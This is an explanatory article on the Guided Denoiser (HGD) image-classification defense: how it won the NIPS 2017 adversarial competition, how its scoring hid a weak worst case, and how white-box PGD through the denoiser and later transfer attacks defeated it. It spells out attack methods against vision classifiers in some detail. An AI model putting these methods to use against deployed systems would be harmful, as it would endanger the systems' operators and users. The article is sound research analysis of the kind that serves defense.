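
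The direct attack was also weak. The adversarially trained network scored 69.8% against it and 58.0% against the images made for Inception v3, although an attacker with more information should do at least as well. Stronger attacks were available. Tramèr and colleagues had written that their method, ensemble adversarial training, does not withstand white-box iterated attacks or single-step attacks that begin with a small random step. They reported error rates close to those of an earlier Inception v3, which at ε = 16 mislabeled 58% of images under a two-step attack and 65% under the attack with a random step. They had designed the method to resist transfer attacks, so beating it would have been a modest achievement even in a true white-box test.

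Judging by more recent results, HGD's 75.2% at ε = 4 would have been remarkable if the attacker had known about the denoiser. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Under AutoAttack with full access and the same budget, their accuracy averaged 46.7%. On unaltered images, they averaged 8.5 points below ordinary versions of the same architectures, whereas HGD lowered accuracy by half a point. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes a 2024 model that is more accurate than HGD on unaltered photographs, at 79.1%, but only 53.1% accurate under AutoAttack.

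Liao and colleagues thought white-box attacks were less likely in practice and that defending against black-box ones mattered more. That justifies giving the Inception v4 results more weight, but not skipping the white-box test, which would have taken little extra work. Training HGD already involved backpropagating through the classifier and into the denoiser, and an informed attacker would only have had to continue back to the pixels. Gu and Rigazio had run this kind of test in a 2014 paper that Liao and colleagues cited.

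## How did the denoiser win the NIPS 2017 competition?

Liao and colleagues had chosen all the attacks in their own tests, but in the NIPS 2017 competition, other teams wrote most of the attacks and wanted them to succeed. Google Brain ran the contest from July 4 to October 1, 2017. The conference, now called NeurIPS, had selected it and four others from 23 proposals for its first competition track. According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track*, there was no prize money, but top entrants could present their work at the conference.

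### Three tracks and 5,000 secret images

Teams could enter any of three tracks. In the untargeted attack track, they submitted a program that alters images so that an unknown classifier misclassifies them. In the targeted track, the program also received a wrong label for each image and had to make classifiers return that label. In the defense track, teams submitted a classifier that should label images correctly even after an attack. The organizers ran all the programs.

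The organizers wanted teams to be able to reuse existing ImageNet classifiers, but on images that nobody had trained on. They therefore collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labeled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier, and checked the labels by hand. They gave the teams 1,000 of these images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final.

These images were much easier to classify than ordinary ImageNet photographs. Tramèr and colleagues, whose adversarially trained network was a baseline in the contest, write that the organizers intended this. They report that their network labeled 97.9% of the unaltered images correctly. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, measured a 3.1% error rate for an undefended Inception v3 on the development images. The same classifier had misclassified 23.3% of the ImageNet photographs that Liao and colleagues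 used. A competition score of 95% is therefore not comparable with HGD's 69% to 75% in Liao and colleagues' own tests.

Each program had 500 seconds to process each batch of 100 images on a machine with one graphics processor. If it ran out of time, the organizers stopped it and moved on to the next batch. This limit affected attackers more than defenders. An iterative attack needs a forward and a backward pass through every model it targets at every step, so an attacker who adds models has time for fewer steps. Four of the five best untargeted attacks took between 421 and 497 seconds per batch, while the winning defense took 51.

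The organizers held optional development rounds on August 1, September 1 and September 15, and scored them the same way as the final, but on the development images. They also gave teams a toolkit with sample attacks and defenses and a script for running them against each other. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses.

### Every attack ran before any defense

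For the final, Kurakin and colleagues divided the 5,000 images into 50 batches of 100 and drew a perturbation budget for each batch at random from ε = 4, 8, 12 and 16. They ran every attack on every batch, giving it the images and the budget. If an attack changed a pixel by more than the budget allowed, the organizers clipped the change. They then ran every defense on all the resulting images.

An attack program therefore could not submit an image to a defense, see its output and try again, so these were transfer attacks without queries. Teams could still prepare for the defenses they expected. Most defenders were likely to start from the same few public ImageNet classifiers, so attackers computed their perturbations on those.

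Attackers could also work with several adversarially trained classifiers that were public. The strongest was the baseline from Tramèr and colleagues, an Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training. They published its weights after the first development round, after which any team could compute gradients through it. Many defenders built their entries on the same network, so an attack on the public weights also targeted a component of those entries.

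Some attackers also tried to allow for defenses that process the input. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, applied small random distortions to each image while computing an untargeted attack, so that the perturbation would still work if a defense altered the image slightly. But no other team had access to TSAIL's denoisers.

### How the organizers scored a defense

A defense earned one point for each adversarial image that it labeled correctly. Its score was

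S(d) = (1 / (|A| · N)) · Σₐ Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ]

where A is the set of attacks, |A| is the number of attacks in it, N is the number of images, Iₖ is the k-th image and yₖ its correct label. The bracket equals 1 if the defense d returns the correct label for the image that attack a made from Iₖ, and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over every attack and every image, so the score is the defense's average accuracy, with every attack counting equally.

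The set A included both untargeted and targeted attacks. The organizers excluded any attack that crashed or ran out of time on part of the dataset, so that faulty programs would not affect the defenses' scores. They scored untargeted attacks by the share of images misclassified across all defenses, and targeted attacks by the share given the chosen wrong label.

After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated a worst-case score for each defense:

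W(d) = minₐ (1 / N) · Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ]

This is the defense's accuracy against whichever submitted attack hurt it most. It played no part in the ranking.

### The winning entry

TSAIL's entry used four classifiers, each with its own feature-guided denoiser, whereas the system in the HGD paper usually had one of each. Two of the classifiers, an Inception v3 and an Inception-ResNet v2, came from Tramèr and colleagues and had ensemble adversarial training. The other two, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101, were ordinary networks. TSAIL's system ran each image through all four denoiser-classifier pairs, averaged their logits, and returned the label with the highest average.

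The team trained the denoisers on a different set of images from the one in the paper's main experiments. The supplement by Liao and colleagues lists 14 kinds of input. The team made one image of each kind from each of 15,000 photographs, which gave 210,000 training images, and made 70,000 validation images the same way from another 5,000 photographs. The perturbation budget was always 16, the largest in the contest, whereas it varied from 1 to 16 in the main experiments.

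Two of the 14 kinds involved no attack. One was the unaltered photograph, and the other had random noise that moved every value up or down by 16. Three were FGSM attacks on one to three networks. The other nine were iterated attacks on seven or eight networks at once, some with equal steps and others with shrinking steps. Three of the nine were adaptive in the sense that they tried a quick attack first and moved to slower ones, with up to 20 steps, only if the image had not yet fooled all eight networks.

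This training set resembled many of the perturbations that the denoisers met in the contest. Most attack entries used iterated gradient methods on a group of models, according to Sharma and colleagues, and so did nine of TSAIL's training attacks. The eight networks in those training attacks also appear to be the same eight that TSAIL used in its own untargeted attack entry, and other leading attackers chose overlapping lists.

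The choice of classifiers probably helped too. TSAIL, Huang and the fourth-placed team did not report using ResNet-152 or ResNeXt-101 for their untargeted attacks. An attack aimed at the usual networks had to transfer to these two, even if it worked on the others. No entry used the same four classifiers without denoisers, so the contest results cannot separate the effect of the denoisers from that of averaging several networks.

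TSAIL also won both attack tracks. Its untargeted attack, iterated FGSM with momentum, made the defenses misclassify 78.2% of images on average, and its targeted attack produced the chosen label on 40.2%. The session program, *Competition I* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017), lists the speakers Yinpeng Dong, Fangzhou Liao and Tianyu Pang as winners of both the attack and defense competitions. The organizers ran every attack against every defense, so TSAIL's defense presumably also faced TSAIL's own attacks.

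### First on average, far from first in the worst case

These are the organizers' results for the top five defenses, the defense with the best worst-case score, and the best baseline, Tramèr and colleagues' network on its own.

| Rank | Team | Points | Average score | Worst-case score | Median seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 691,044 | 0.953 | 0.118 | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 669,555 | 0.924 | 0.252 | 126 |
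| 3 | Anil Thomas | 663,259 | 0.915 | 0.267 | 97 |
| 4 | erko | 661,172 | 0.912 | 0.292 | 87 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 660,180 | 0.911 | 0.068 | 129 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 632,011 | 0.872 | 0.536 | 17 |
| 56 | Baseline | 560,358 | 0.773 | 0.019 | 17 |

TSAIL's average score was three percentage points higher than the second-placed team's, while only 1.3 points separated second place from fifth. TSAIL was also the fastest of the top five.

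Against the most effective attack it faced, however, TSAIL labeled only 11.8% of the images correctly, or 592 out of 5,000. Three of the next four teams had worst-case scores more than twice as high. Rafael Moraes, who finished 24th, had the highest, at 53.6%. An attacker who could choose the most effective submitted attack against each defense would therefore have succeeded much more often against TSAIL's than against Moraes's.

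The two columns are compatible because so many attacks went into the average. The organizers do not state how many attacks they counted, but the number can be inferred from the table. Dividing TSAIL's points by its unrounded score gives

691,044 / 0.953164 ≈ 725,000

and 725,000 / 5,000 images = 145 attacks. The other rows give the same result. Teams had submitted 156 attacks, so the organizers must have dropped 11, presumably for crashing or running out of time.

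With 145 attacks, each one determines 1/145 of the score, or about 0.7 percentage points. The attack that defeated TSAIL on 88.2% of images therefore cost it

0.882 / 145 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 percentage points. Had the organizers excluded that attack, TSAIL's score would have risen only from 0.953 to 0.959. A defense could fail completely against one attack and still score as high as 0.993.

The same numbers suggest that TSAIL faced few attacks this strong. It lost 4.7 points in all, but Sharma and colleagues found that its system mislabeled 1.7% of the development images even when they were unaltered. If the rate was similar on the secret images, attacks accounted for only about 3.0 of the 4.7 points. That would leave room for at most five attacks as damaging as the worst one, and only if the other 140 had no effect. So the winning defense withstood nearly all the attacks that other teams sent,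 but at least one team had an attack that it could not handle.

### How weak attacks filled the average

Many of the 145 attacks posed little threat to any good defense. Targeted attacks made up 65 of the 156 submissions, or 42%, and the attackers found that these hardly transferred between networks. TSAIL saw no transfer in its targeted attacks and concentrated on networks that defenders were likely to use. Another team, FatFingers, found that targeted attacks computed on one network could make a different network less accurate but almost never produced the chosen label.

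A defense received a point whenever it returned the correct label, so it gained from every targeted attack that had no effect. Kurakin and colleagues describe targeted attacks as much weaker than untargeted ones. Each targeted attack failed to produce its chosen label even once against at least one defense.

The untargeted attacks also varied widely. The best entry fooled the defenses on 78.2% of images on average. The organizers' best baseline attack was plain FGSM, which took a single gradient step on one undefended network. It fooled the defenses on 34.6% of images and ranked 44th, so about half of the untargeted entries did no better than this simple method.

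The score therefore depends on which attacks other people submitted and how many of each. If 30 more teams had submitted copies of the attack that beat TSAIL, TSAIL's score would have been about 0.81, although the defense, the most damaging attack and the worst-case score would have been the same.

The baseline's results show how much the pool of attacks mattered. In the first development round, the baseline, Tramèr and colleagues' network, came first among 70 submissions with a score of 95.3%, ahead of the second-placed defense's 89.9%. TSAIL won the final two months later with the same 95.3%, but the baseline scored only 77.3% there and came 56th. The two rounds used different images, but the organizers had selected both sets in the same way, so most of the baseline's fall must have come from stronger attacks, including attacks on its newly published weights.

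A worst-case score, like any measured robust accuracy, is only an upper bound on a defense's true robustness. Moraes's defense scored 53.6% against the most effective attack that entrants found under the contest's rules. An attacker with the defense's weights, or with more than five seconds per image, might have lowered that score.

The organizers' tables do not show which attack reduced TSAIL to 11.8%, but one candidate is the entry from a team at Preferred Networks, a Japanese company. The team trained a neural network in advance to turn photographs into adversarial examples against eight classifiers. The network could then alter an image in a single forward pass, so the attack took only 76 seconds per batch and was not held back by the time limit that constrained its rivals. It erased fine textures and added patterns that looked like jigsaw pieces, and many classifiers then labeled the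 pictures "jigsaw puzzle".

This attack ranked fourth by average score. Akiba, one of its creators, reports in *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition* that it came first when another participant re-ranked the attacks with a method similar to PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages. Akiba takes this as a sign that the attack was especially effective against the top defenses. TSAIL had trained its denoisers only on FGSM and its iterated variants, so perturbations generated by a network would have been unfamiliar to them. Sharma and colleagues later fooled TSAIL's defense on all 1,000 development images with an attack of this type, though at ε = 32, twice the largest perturbation the contest allowed.

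### Defenses built on a public network

Tramèr and colleagues observe that entries using ensemble adversarial training did better against the attacks that hurt them most. The best example is Moraes's defense, which randomly perturbed each image and then passed it to the Inception-ResNet v2 that Tramèr and colleagues had published. The defense kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack, including those that teams had computed from that network's weights.

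Ensemble adversarial training can't have been the whole explanation, since two of TSAIL's four classifiers had it as well. The baseline had nothing else, and its worst-case score was 1.9%, far below TSAIL's. A comparison of three entries built on the baseline network gives a better idea of what made the difference:

| What happened to the image before the baseline network | Average score | Worst-case score |
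|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.773 | 0.019 |
| Random resizing and padding (iyswim) | 0.924 | 0.252 |
| Random perturbation (Rafael Moraes) | 0.872 | 0.536 |

The iyswim team enlarged each image to a random size, placed it at a random position within a slightly larger frame and sometimes flipped it. The team repeated this 30 times per image and averaged the predictions. Both this method and Moraes's made the network far more accurate under attack without any new training.

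A likely reason is that attackers had computed many perturbations on the bare network, and even a modest change to the image spoiled them. An experiment by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, the independent researcher behind the fourth-placed team erko, supports this. His defense replaced each pixel value with the median of a small window, two pixels by two, and averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained networks. He tested an ensemble of four such networks with and without the filter, at ε = 16:

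| Networks used to compute the attack | Error without the filter | Error with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The same four adversarially trained networks | 100% | 39.4% |
| Seven ordinary networks | 28.8% | 35.0% |

The filter cut the error on attacks aimed directly at the four networks by more than half, but slightly raised it on attacks from other networks. Berdibekov also found that the filter barely helped ordinary classifiers, and concluded that it was probably not removing the perturbation at all. He noted that the direct attack was "not exactly a white-box attack", because he had computed it without the filter. The attacker was therefore oblivious to the filter, as in the "white-box" tests by Liao and colleagues.

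Many of the contest's attackers were in a similar position. They could have the exact weights of a classifier inside a defense without knowing anything about what the defender had put in front of it. This especially suited TSAIL's entry, because two of its classifiers were public networks that attackers commonly targeted, and HGD had already proved good at correcting perturbations computed on an undefended classifier.

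The contest's rules required entrants to publish their submissions, and TSAIL released the code for its winning entry. During the contest, only TSAIL could have computed gradients through the denoisers and classifiers together.

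## How was the denoiser broken?

Two groups broke HGD in early 2018, both by computing gradients through the denoiser and classifier together. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published their attack in February, about two months after Liao and colleagues released the HGD paper. Athalye and Carlini, then at MIT and UC Berkeley, published theirs in April, before TSAIL presented HGD at CVPR.

### The first break

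Uesato and colleagues wanted to know whether recent defenses had removed adversarial examples or had only made them harder for certain attacks to find. They looked for the strongest defense of each type, and for two types they chose the ideas behind the top two entries in the NIPS competition. They tested each idea on its own. For HGD, they put one logits-guided denoiser in front of one classifier, whereas the winning entry had used four denoiser-classifier pairs.

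They first repeated the "white-box" test from the HGD paper, computing adversarial examples on the bare classifier and then passing them through the denoiser. The system labeled 75% of them correctly. They then ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, and accuracy fell to 0%.

Both tests used a budget of ε = 2, half the smallest budget in the contest or in the tests by Liao and colleagues. The denoiser's training examples had budgets from 1 to 16, so the size of the perturbations cannot explain the failure. The new perturbations differed from the training examples because the attackers had computed them through the denoiser.

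Uesato and colleagues used a slightly modified PGD. Instead of raising the usual loss, they lowered the margin

z_y − max z_j  (over all labels j ≠ y)

where z_y is the logit of the correct label and z_j the logit of a wrong one, both computed from the denoised image. The margin is positive while the correct label has the highest score and negative once a wrong label overtakes it. Carlini and Wagner had introduced losses of this kind, which are often easier to optimize because logits respond more linearly to the input than probabilities do. Uesato and colleagues also replaced the fixed step size with Adam, an optimizer that researchers commonly use to train networks.

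### The second break

The second attack showed that these modifications were unnecessary. Athalye and Carlini examined HGD and Pixel Deflection, the two CVPR 2018 defenses whose papers claimed white-box security. They used TSAIL's own code and trained weights, so a faulty reimplementation could not explain HGD's failure. They ran ordinary PGD with the usual loss through the denoiser and classifier at ε = 4, which reduced HGD's accuracy to 0%. Liao and colleagues had measured 75.2% at the same budget.

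Athalye and Carlini also used gradients through HGD to run a targeted attack with randomly chosen labels, and it succeeded every time. Producing one particular label out of 1,000 is much harder than causing any error, because ImageNet has many similar classes and an untargeted attack may only have to turn one breed of dog into another. In the NIPS competition, where attackers could not compute gradients through the defenses, the best targeted attack had produced the chosen label on 40.2% of images on average.

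They used a white-box attack and described their methods as "a direct application of existing techniques". Their only adaptation to HGD was to include the denoiser when computing the gradient.

Both groups describe HGD as a denoiser in front of a single classifier, and neither reports an attack on TSAIL's full competition entry. The entry averaged its classifiers' logits, which is a differentiable operation, so the same method would apply, with more computation per step. Two of the four classifiers were trained with ensemble adversarial training, which might have preserved some accuracy at small budgets. However, Zhou and colleagues later found that a denoiser such as HGD can make an adversarially trained classifier significantly less robust to white-box attack. Uesato and colleagues argued that such combinations would not affect their main point, the gap between a defense's reported accuracy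 and its accuracy under a better attack.

### Why existing tools were enough

To attack the whole system, an attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels. The chain rule gives it as a product:

∇ₓL(f(D(x)), y) = J_D(x)ᵀ · g

Here g is the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the denoised image D(x), and the Jacobian J_D(x) records how much each value in the denoised image changes when each input value changes. For a photograph with 268,000 values, the Jacobian has about 72 billion entries. Attackers don't need to construct it, because backpropagation computes the product directly in one backward pass.

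HGD's output is the input minus a predicted perturbation, D(x) = x − dx̂, so the gradient splits into two parts:

∇ₓL(f(D(x)), y) = g − J_dx̂(x)ᵀ · g

The first part is the effect that changing the pixels would have if the denoiser kept subtracting the same perturbation. The second corrects for the denoiser's response to the change. An oblivious attacker leaves out the second part and computes g at the undenoised image, so the denoiser cancels many of the attacker's changes. An attacker who includes both parts can look for changes that the denoiser will leave alone or even amplify.

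For this to work well, the denoiser needs useful derivatives and must always give the same output for the same image. HGD met both conditions. Its U-net had useful derivatives because Liao and colleagues built it from convolutions, batch normalization (which rescales a layer's values), rectified linear units (which replace negative values with zero) and bilinear upsampling. It also had no randomness, so a gradient computed at one step still applied at the next. Some other purifiers of the period, including PixelDefend and Pixel Deflection, lacked one of these properties and took more work to break.

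HGD therefore failed differently from defenses that rely on gradient masking. Liao and colleagues had criticized those defenses for making white-box examples harder to construct without fixing the underlying vulnerability, and had noted that attackers could bypass them with examples computed on other models. HGD resisted such examples in their tests, but its gradients were intact, and the most direct white-box attack defeated it.

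### A two-dimensional example

A linear classifier with two inputs shows how a denoiser can completely remove one attack and leave the system open to another. Let

f(x) = w · x, with w = (3, 1)

and suppose that a positive score is correct. The clean point (0.5, −0.5) has a score of 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.

Both weights are positive, so the most damaging attack on f lowers both inputs by the full budget. Whatever the budget, the perturbation lies along the direction (1, 1). A defender who has seen only attacks on f might therefore build a denoiser D that removes everything in that direction:

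D(x) = x − ((x₁ + x₂)/2) · (1, 1) = ((x₁ − x₂)/2, (x₂ − x₁)/2)

The clean point has no component along (1, 1), so D leaves it unchanged. The score of the defended system works out as

f(D(x)) = 3(x₁ − x₂)/2 + (x₂ − x₁)/2 = x₁ − x₂

This is another linear classifier, with weights (1, −1). The most damaging attack on it lowers the first input and raises the second. With a budget of ε = 0.6, the two attacks give these results:

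| Attack | Attacked point | Score of f alone | Score of f(D(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Computed on f alone (oblivious) | (−0.1, −1.1) | −1.4 | 1 |
| Computed on f(D(x)) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The oblivious attack easily fools the bare classifier but not the defended system, because D restores the clean point exactly. The attack computed through D fools the defended system because it perturbs the point in a different direction, where D has nothing to remove.

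This denoiser offers some protection. An attack can lower a linear score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 4ε for f and 2ε for f(D(x)). Starting from a score of 1, the attacker needs a budget above 0.25 to fool the bare classifier and above 0.5 to fool the defended one. The oblivious attack doesn't measure this protection, because it leaves the defended score at 1 at every budget.

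Cleaning can also make a system easier to fool. Suppose f has three inputs with weights (13, 1, 1), so the attack on f lies along (1, 1, 1). Removing that direction changes the weights to (8, −4, −4). The sum of their absolute values rises from 15 to 16, so an attacker needs a slightly smaller budget. Gu and Rigazio had found a much larger effect of this kind with their autoencoders.

In the two-input example, the defender cannot solve the problem by also removing the new direction, (1, −1), because the clean point lies along it. A denoiser that removed both directions would turn every input into (0, 0). The defended system is most vulnerable to changes along the direction it uses to classify clean inputs. Photographs have far more dimensions and denoisers are not linear, so a better denoiser might find a useful compromise. But it would still have to preserve whatever the classifier uses,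 which an attacker can try to change.

Gu and Rigazio had suspected that their autoencoder's blind spots came from training it without reference to the classification task. HGD was trained with a loss computed from the classifier's late layers, yet it still had adversarial examples for every test image at ε = 2. This suggests that using the classifier in the loss is not enough when the training examples come only from attacks on the classifier without the denoiser.

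### How much the original test had missed

Uesato and colleagues defined a system's obscurity to an attack as its true adversarial risk minus the risk that the attack measures:

obscurity to attack a = R − R̂ₐ

If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, R is the share of images that some perturbation within the budget can make the system misclassify, and R̂ₐ is the share it misclassifies under attack a. Researchers normally don't know R, so they can only put a lower bound on the obscurity, using the strongest attack they have found.

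For HGD at ε = 2, the attack on the bare classifier gave a measured risk of 25%. PGD on the whole system then fooled it on every image, which put the true risk on those images at 100%. HGD's obscurity to the first attack was therefore

100% − 25% = 75 percentage points

This was the largest gap among the five defenses in the study. For the adversarially trained network, Uesato and colleagues found no gap.

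A gap of 75 points is close to the maximum possible for HGD. Liao and colleagues had measured its accuracy on unaltered photographs at 76.2%, so an attack with no effect would have produced a measured risk of about 24%. The attack on the bare classifier raised the risk only about one percentage point above that. HGD would probably have misclassified almost all the images it got wrong in the first test even without the attack.

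Obscurity depends on the attack as well as the defense. HGD's obscurity at ε = 2 was zero against PGD on the whole system, because the attack found an adversarial example for every image. Uesato and colleagues call a system transparent if some efficient attack measures its risk accurately. HGD was transparent by that definition, so its weakness had been easy to measure from the start.

They recommend transparency partly because it lets a defender train against strong attacks. Adversarial training has to generate new adversarial examples at every step, which would be impractical if each one took a long search. HGD's designers could have generated examples through the denoiser during training, as Zhou and colleagues later did with partial success.

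Uesato and colleagues also suggest that researchers can spot a poor test, before running a better one, by asking whether its attack would find the defended system's adversarial examples if there were any. An attack on the bare classifier fails this check because more steps only bring it closer to the best attack on the bare classifier. In the two-input example, it ends at (−0.1, −1.1) however long it runs, and the defended system classifies that point correctly. Uesato and colleagues also warn that a transfer attack is not reliable just because it uses the defended system's own classifier weights, since the two systems may share nearly all of their parameters and still have different adversarial examples.

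### The dispute over oblivious attackers

Neither attack contradicted the accuracy figures in the HGD paper. Liao and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks were oblivious, and argued that black-box attacks mattered more because real attackers were less likely to have a system's weights. The disagreement was over whether a defense that works only against attackers without the weights is worth having.

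Athalye and Carlini argued that withstanding an oblivious attacker, one who doesn't know a defense is present, was no longer an achievement because many published defenses already did so. Carlini and Wagner had defined this attacker in 2017 only to show that some defenses failed even against an extremely weak opponent. Athalye and Carlini also argued that any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be present and try to get around it.

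They also pointed out that a black-box attacker, unlike an oblivious one, may know about the defense and lack only its exact parameters. Liao and colleagues' argument about how often attackers have the weights therefore supports testing against black-box attackers, but not testing only against oblivious ones. Both test sets in the HGD paper came from oblivious attacks, because even the "black-box" images were made by attacking a classifier without a denoiser. Liao and colleagues did not test HGD against an attacker who knew about the denoiser but lacked its weights.

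How likely a defense is to face an informed attacker depends on where it is used. Liao and colleagues mentioned identity authentication and autonomous driving as reasons to study adversarial examples, and attackers of such systems would have strong motives to investigate how they worked. However, many companies keep their models private, and the contest organizers chose not to let attackers inspect the defenses. HGD's code and weights were public by the time of the second attack, so anyone using the released version would have been exposed to the attack that Athalye and Carlini carried out.

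Uesato and colleagues thought much of the reported progress on white-box robustness was illusory, but they credited HGD and ensemble adversarial training with real progress against black-box attackers. However, they used "black-box" and "oblivious" almost as synonyms, so their praise does not show how HGD would do against a black-box attacker who knew about the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini expected it to do badly because, in their experience, defenses that failed against white-box attackers tended to fail against black-box ones too. They did not run a black-box attack on HGD in their paper.

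Later researchers largely adopted the stricter standard. Zhou and colleagues, for example, wrote that security against oblivious attacks is far from enough for practical use, and tested HGD against attackers with full access to the denoiser.

### What TSAIL wrote afterwards

TSAIL did not publish a detailed reply to either attack, but its members discussed the HGD paper with both groups. Uesato and colleagues thank Fangzhou Liao and Ming Liang for these discussions, and Athalye and Carlini thank Liao.

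In May 2018, after both attacks had appeared, Liao and colleagues released a revised version of their paper. They kept the footnote about oblivious attacks but still called the method "very robust against both white-box and black-box attacks" in the conclusion. They cited neither attack, so a reader of that version would not learn that anyone had reduced HGD's accuracy to zero. The revision may simply match the conference text, which they could have finished before the second attack appeared.

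In the README of its code repository, TSAIL presents Guided-Denoise as the winning submission to the NIPS competition and explains how to generate attacks and train the denoiser. As of March 2026, the README did not mention the two breaks or attackers who know about the denoiser.

The closest thing to an acknowledgment came in March 2018, between the two attacks, in the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues. All six members of TSAIL are among its 23 authors. In a survey of existing defenses, they write that pre-processing and denoising have failed in the white-box case, where the attacker knows about the defense. They do not say that HGD had failed this way, and the organizers rather than TSAIL may have drafted the passage. They add that denoising can work in practice in the black-box case, citing TSAIL's victory in the competition as evidence.

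## Did it at least hold against attackers who could not see it?

The white-box breaks did not show how well HGD would do against black-box attacks, and in early 2018 its record against them looked good. It had won the NIPS contest, and both the organizers and Uesato and colleagues had credited it with success against such attacks.

Some of the best evidence in its favor came from researchers who were building a stronger attack. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, reproduced the top three defenses from the NIPS competition and attacked them with images computed on eight public networks. They used the same mix of budgets as the contest, from ε = 4 to 16. These are the shares of images that each defense misclassified:

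| Attack | TSAIL (HGD) | iyswim | Anil Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 14.0% | 35.6% | 30.9% |
| With momentum | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| With random resizing | 22.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| With both | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% |

The strongest attack fooled the second- and third-placed defenses on about two thirds of images, but no attack fooled HGD on more than 22.7%. The attack with momentum was TSAIL's own winning entry. In the contest's official results, it fooled TSAIL's defense on 13.6% of images, close to the 14.9% measured here.

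However, the comparison favored HGD in two ways. The eight source networks appear to be the ones TSAIL had used to make many of its denoisers' training images. And random resizing was the method behind the iyswim defense, which several of the same researchers had built, so their attack accounted for how iyswim worked but not for a denoiser.

### Three ways to make an attack transfer

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, compare making a transfer attack to training a classifier. An attack fitted too closely to its source model fails on other models, as a classifier fitted too closely to its training images fails on new ones. Xie and colleagues measured this overfitting at ε = 15. Iterated FGSM on Inception v3 fooled that network on 99.9% of images but fooled Inception v4 on only 14.8%, while a single FGSM step fooled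 Inception v4 on 23.5%.

Momentum reduces the overfitting by combining the gradients from all the steps so far:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The attacker then moves each pixel value according to the sign of gₜ₊₁ instead of the sign of the latest gradient. Dividing by the L1 norm gives each gradient the same total size, and with μ = 1 the earlier ones keep their full weight. Directions that raise the loss at every step therefore contribute far more to the sum than those that raise it at only one. In the same test, momentum increased the success rate on Inception v4 from 14.8% to 36.6%.

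With random resizing, the attacker enlarges the image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random positions before computing some of the gradients. The perturbation then has to work on many slightly different versions of the image, so it cannot depend on exactly how the pixels align with the source model's filters. Adding random resizing to the momentum attack raised its success rate on Inception v4 to 63.9%.

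The third change came partly from Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu, who had co-written the HGD paper. Their 2019 paper, *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, compared maps of the image regions that different classifiers relied on. The maps were similar across ordinary classifiers but different for HGD and other defenses. A perturbation that closely fits the regions an ordinary classifier uses may therefore miss those that matter to a defended one.

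Their remedy was to find a perturbation that works on shifted copies of the image as well. The attacker maximizes

Σ wᵢⱼ · L(f(Tᵢⱼ(x′)), y)

where Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels one way and j pixels the other, and the weights wᵢⱼ are smaller for larger shifts. Shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction give 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. But convolutional networks respond in nearly the same way to a slightly shifted image, so the gradients are nearly the same apart from the shift. The attacker can therefore compute one gradient and replace each entry with a weighted average of its neighbors, which smooths the gradient and makes the perturbation coarser.

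Smoothing probably also helped the attacks because HGD had learned to remove fine-grained noise. With Inception v3 as the source and ε = 16, smoothing raised single-step FGSM's success rate against HGD from 2.1% to 18.4%, almost nine times as high. Against an Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training and no denoiser, smoothing raised the rate from 15.6% to 28.2%.

### The lead disappears in 2019

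Dong and colleagues tested the competition version of HGD on 1,000 images from the NIPS contest, with an L-infinity budget of ε = 16. The table gives each attack's success rate, which is the share of attacked images that HGD misclassified.

| Source of the attack | FGSM | Momentum | Random resizing | Random resizing and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 9.7% | 38.3% |
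| Inception v4 | 2.6% | 9.6% | 14.6% | 40.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 3.9% | 19.6% | 32.4% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-152 v2 | 3.6% | 15.1% | 32.6% | 51.8% |
| All four together | 4.9% | 38.6% | 57.7% | 82.6% |

The best attack used four ordinary classifiers without a denoiser as its source models, but it still fooled HGD on 82.6% of images, the iyswim defense on 81.4% and the third-placed NIPS entry on 83.1%. HGD had lost its lead over the other winners. Dong and colleagues concluded that such defenses "cannot be deployed in real-world applications".

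Even without smoothing, attacks on the four ordinary networks did much better against HGD than Xie and colleagues had done with eight. The larger average budget must explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that TSAIL had trained the denoisers on attacks against those eight networks, and the training apparently helped much less against perturbations from a different group.

Dong and colleagues chose the amount of smoothing after measuring success against HGD and four other defenses, which a real attacker without access would not have been able to do. Once they published the setting, though, anyone could use it.

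They also ran tests with an L2 budget, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so some pixels can change more if others change less. Their limit allowed a root-mean-square change of up to 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. With all four sources, random resizing fooled HGD on 58.9% of images, and smoothing raised this only to 63.2%. Smoothing therefore gave a large benefit only in the L-infinity tests.

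### A standard target

HGD became a routine test for new transfer attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) includes it among seven defenses, and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) still uses the top three NIPS entries. Older attacks crafted on a single source model can still look weak against HGD. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports that, with Inception v3 as the source, the random-resizing attack succeeds 6.9% of the time and the smoothing attack 16.9%.

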